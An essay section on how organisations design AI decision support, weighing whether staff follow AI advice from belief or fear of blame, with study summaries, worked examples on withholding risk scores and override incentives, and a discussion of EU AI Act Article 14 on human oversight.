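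## What each explanation implies for the design of AI decision support

An organisation that gives its staff AI advice has to decide what to show them and how to treat those who make wrong decisions. If staff follow the advice because they believe it, the aim is to make their belief match its quality, and better information can help. If they follow it to avoid blame, a doctor who knows that a warning is probably false may still act on it, so the organisation also has to change the consequences of disagreeing with it.

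### Showing how accurate the advice is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested how learning an AI advisor's accuracy affects whether people take its advice. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and tried to pick the honest one. After judging five transcripts, they saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch.

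| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who didn't see the score expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, regardless of its actual accuracy. Showing the score therefore changed behaviour only when it corrected a mistaken belief, as the belief view predicts.

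The benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Seeing the score made people follow a bad AI less, but with the worst AI they finished with about the same accuracy (25%) as people who didn't see it (26%). Those who saw the score had simply started lower, at about 25% instead of 31%, before anyone mentioned an AI. Some of them also kept switching to the advice of an AI they knew was worse than a random guess.

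The score also described the transcripts in front of them, which no real system's score can do. A hospital can only report past accuracy, and an overall figure can mislead. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and the software correctly classifies 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. A doctor looking at an alarm needs the 16% figure, preferably calculated for similar patients, more than the 95% figure.

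An AI's track record seems to influence people more than its statements of confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people thought it was right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. The paper also describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy, presumably because they became warier of good and bad answers alike.

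*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes evidence that people can do better when an AI overstates its confidence. This makes sense if they otherwise give good advice too little weight. But staff who discovered the exaggeration would have reason to distrust every later confidence figure.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations help with some tasks and not others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

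Another experiment used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about six questions out of ten.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
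| Its answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 60%, and only the group in the last row beat that. A likely reason is that readers can notice a bad step in a verbal argument, but find it hard to compare a paragraph about a visual pattern with the pattern itself. Each group had only 20 people, though. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so one is probably a copying mistake.

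*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports making explanations easy to check. In question-answering games, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Explanations and responsibility

An explanation might also make the machine seem more responsible for the result. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected their own wrong answer 0.6 times.

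People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice, and the two indirect effects were about equally strong (0.21 and 0.22). Perceived transparency also had a direct effect in the opposite direction (−0.26), as we would expect if understanding the AI helps people catch its errors. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent accepted slightly more wrong advice.

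It looks as if people accept the advice both because they believe it and because it shifts responsibility, but the evidence is weak. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing one had a correlation of 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and 0.11 with accepting wrong advice. With 200 people, either correlation could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated responsibility after finishing the task, and one statement they rated was that the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)". Someone who had copied several answers could honestly agree with that statement without having wanted an excuse.

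### Making it safer to disagree

If staff fear blame for overruling the software, their employer can promise not to punish an override that was reasonable when they made it, even if it turns out badly. The promise is hard to keep when reviewers already know the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this knowledge may affect how evaluators see a judge's reasoning, intentionally or not. A hospital could have reviewers assess the doctor's reasons before they learn what happened to the patient.

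It could also review a random sample of cases in which doctors followed the software. Otherwise investigations start only after bad outcomes, and needless tests rarely lead to complaints. Reviewing errors made by following the software as strictly as errors made by overriding it doesn't mean blaming doctors equally for both. In the running example, a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless test, so the doctor should test patients whose risk is above 20%.

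| Extra blame for a missed illness after overruling a warning | Extra blame for a needless test after following it | The doctor tests if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 1/10 = 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 6/15 = 40% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.25/11.25 = 20% |

A doctor who is blamed equally for a needless scan and a missed illness will be too reluctant to test. Blame has to be proportional to the harm, which here means four times as much blame for a missed illness as for a needless scan. Hospitals can't set blame this precisely, but they can avoid treating a needless scan as seriously as a missed tumour.

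Paperwork can also discourage disagreement, since rules like EAGLE's require a reason only from people who disagree. Matschak and colleagues suggest making people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and justify any change they make to match it. They also suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs. I think the reminder could backfire, because it makes people feel more exposed to blame without making disagreement any safer. Matschak and colleagues didn't test these safeguards, and there don't seem to be any trials of protected overrides in a real workplace.

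### Why withholding advice can improve decisions

Another way to make disagreeing easier is to show people a prediction without a recommendation. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when recommendations were introduced, although the predictions stayed the same. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation derived from a risk score adds no information for someone who already sees the score, so it can only distort the decision.

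But removing the recommendation may not remove the deviation penalty, because a doctor or the patient's lawyer may still treat a high score as an instruction to test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider withholding the score itself when it is close to the threshold for acting.

An invented example shows how this can help. The software gives 100 patients a risk of 12% and another 100 a risk of 24%. The doctor then examines them, and half of each group look well and half look ill. Combining the score with the examination gives the true risks:

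| Software's score | Patients who look well | Patients who look ill |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 18% |
| 24% | 12% | 36% |

With the usual costs, only the 50 patients with a 36% risk should have a test. But a score of 24% amounts to a recommendation to test, and a deviation penalty of 5 lowers the doctor's threshold to 10% for everyone with that score, so the doctor also tests the 50 patients with a 12% risk.

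If the software gives no output for any of the 200 patients, the doctor knows only that the average risk is 9% for those who look well and 27% for those who look ill. The doctor sends the first group home and tests the second.

| Situation | Harm from missed illness | Cost of needless tests | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees the scores and has no fear of blame | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| Doctor sees the scores and fears blame | 48 | 76 | 124 |
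| Software withholds the scores | 36 | 73 | 109 |

Withholding the scores loses 5, because doctors can no longer tell the patients with an 18% risk from those with a 36% risk and test them all. But it also lets doctors who fear blame send home the patients with a 12% risk, which gains 20. Withholding the scores is therefore an improvement only if doctors fear blame. In a hospital with both kinds of doctor, it is an improvement when more than a quarter of them do.

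The example assumes that nobody is penalized for disagreeing when the software stays silent. Staff also have to know that silence means the prediction is uncertain, or they might take it as an all-clear. If a patient later discovers that the hospital had a score of 24% and hid it, the blame may move from the doctor to the hospital.

Withholding a recommendation can give the doctor more information, as when "don't know" is added to software that previously offered only "test" or "don't test". McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with this third option, and no penalty attached to it, some way of giving recommendations always does at least as well as the human alone or the machine alone. They also find that, under certain conditions, a system should slightly reduce how often it gives the recommendation people are afraid to overrule.

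*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested selective advice in an experiment where people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both unaided people and any algorithm working alone. Nobody's job depended on these decisions, so the gain probably came from more useful information rather than reduced fear of blame.

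### Paying people to think for themselves

Organisations can also change the rewards. *When Thinking Pays Off* starts from the observation that checking takes effort while accepting is free. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> be the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer if

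*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one loses nothing and a person would give up 1p to avoid the effort of thinking, the last term is 1/6. Someone who would be right 75% of the time will then accept an AI that is right 60% of the time, because accepting its advice earns an average of 3.6p without effort, while thinking earns 4.5p, which is worth only 3.5p after subtracting the effort.

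The experiment gave 180 people up to five minutes to identify 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer or solve each image themselves. Sixty people worked under each payment scheme.

| Pay for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where humans usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
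| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one seemed to improve accuracy. With the general bonus, people often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer (45% of the time, compared with 17% with no bonus). Some admitted doing this for the money. But with the targeted bonus, people finished fewer images and followed the AI less even where it was better than they were.

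The fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy could be. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a gain of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the study reports 5.0, probably because its weighting method counted the same people many times.

The experiment was about effort, and a payment of a few pence won't reassure a doctor who fears a complaint. Still, employers who want to encourage disagreement could see similar gaming. If they reward every override, or protect every override that comes with a reason, some staff will disagree for the reward and others will learn which reasons are accepted.

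### Where the remedies conflict

Publishing a high accuracy figure helps people who were too sceptical, but it also makes an override look reckless. Bernstein's mock jurors did not assign extra blame for overruling a correct alarm when they knew that half of the AI's alarms were false, but a low false-alarm rate might well increase blame. If acceptance rises after an employer publishes a high accuracy figure, staff may trust the software more, or they may be more afraid of being blamed for overriding it. Publishing the share of false alarms for each type of case is safer than publishing a single high accuracy figure, because it gives staff evidence to cite when they reject a doubtful alarm.

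Another problem is that logging overrides deters both good and bad ones. If a doctor judges risks correctly, every override that fear of blame prevents would have been a good one, because fear lowers a threshold that was already right (20% in the running example). For a doctor who thinks a risk is 15% when it is really 25%, the same fear prevents a mistake. But without a log, the hospital can't find out where its software fails. A reasonable compromise is to log both accepted and rejected advice, give the reasons to the people who improve the software, and keep names out of routine performance reviews. Even this log may change how doctors use the advice, since Almog's freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

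Gazit and colleagues suggest naming an algorithm's developer, so that users see a human who shares the responsibility. This would probably increase adoption of bad advice as well as good. Naming the developer makes more sense if the developer is actually held accountable for errors and therefore has a reason to prevent them, though users may then check the advice less carefully.

A second reading of a scan made mock jurors less likely to side with the patient, but it would take radiologists more time. If they read 100 scans a day, an extra minute on each adds 100 minutes. They could instead read every scan before seeing the AI's result and look again only when they disagree with it. With ten disagreements a day, the second readings would take ten minutes. Reading first would also leave a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

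### Diagnosing the motive from override data

An organisation needs some idea of why its staff follow the software before it chooses a remedy. It can't learn this from the overall rate of agreement, but changes and differences in the rate can help.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff override more often in the kinds of case where the software is often wrong | Well-informed belief | Very little |
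| Staff follow good and bad advice equally often, but become more selective after seeing its record | Poorly informed belief | Show accuracy by type of case |
| Overrides fall when managers start to see names, although the software hasn't changed | Fear of blame | Review accepted and rejected advice in the same way |
| Staff privately report a low risk but still act on the warning | Fear of blame | Protect reasoned overrides, then try withholding borderline scores |
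| Overrides fall when work is busy or when rejecting advice takes extra steps | Saved effort | Make rejecting as quick as accepting |

Each pattern has other possible causes. Overrides often fall after a publicised mistake, for example, but this may be because the mistake convinced staff that the warnings deserve attention. Staff who reject only the riskier recommendations may be afraid of blame or just cautious. An organisation can get a clearer answer by introducing the named log in a random half of its teams first, and by asking a sample of staff for risk estimates that their managers will never see.

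I would start by removing any extra work for people who disagree with the advice, since this is cheap and makes the remaining data easier to interpret. The organisation can then use private estimates to decide whether to spend money on better information or on changing how it reviews mistakes.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, 2026) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override it or decide not to use it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

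The rule doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

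Article 14 mainly addresses belief and inattention. It lets people override the system but has no provision to protect them from blame for doing so. Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, arguing that override rights must be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available".

The duty also falls on the companies that supply the systems, but the organisations that use them control many causes of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists workload, training and accountability among these causes. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, or will make users so suspicious that they reject good advice.

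The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border work. Someone who doubts a match then has a colleague who might agree, but each may also assume that the other has checked properly.
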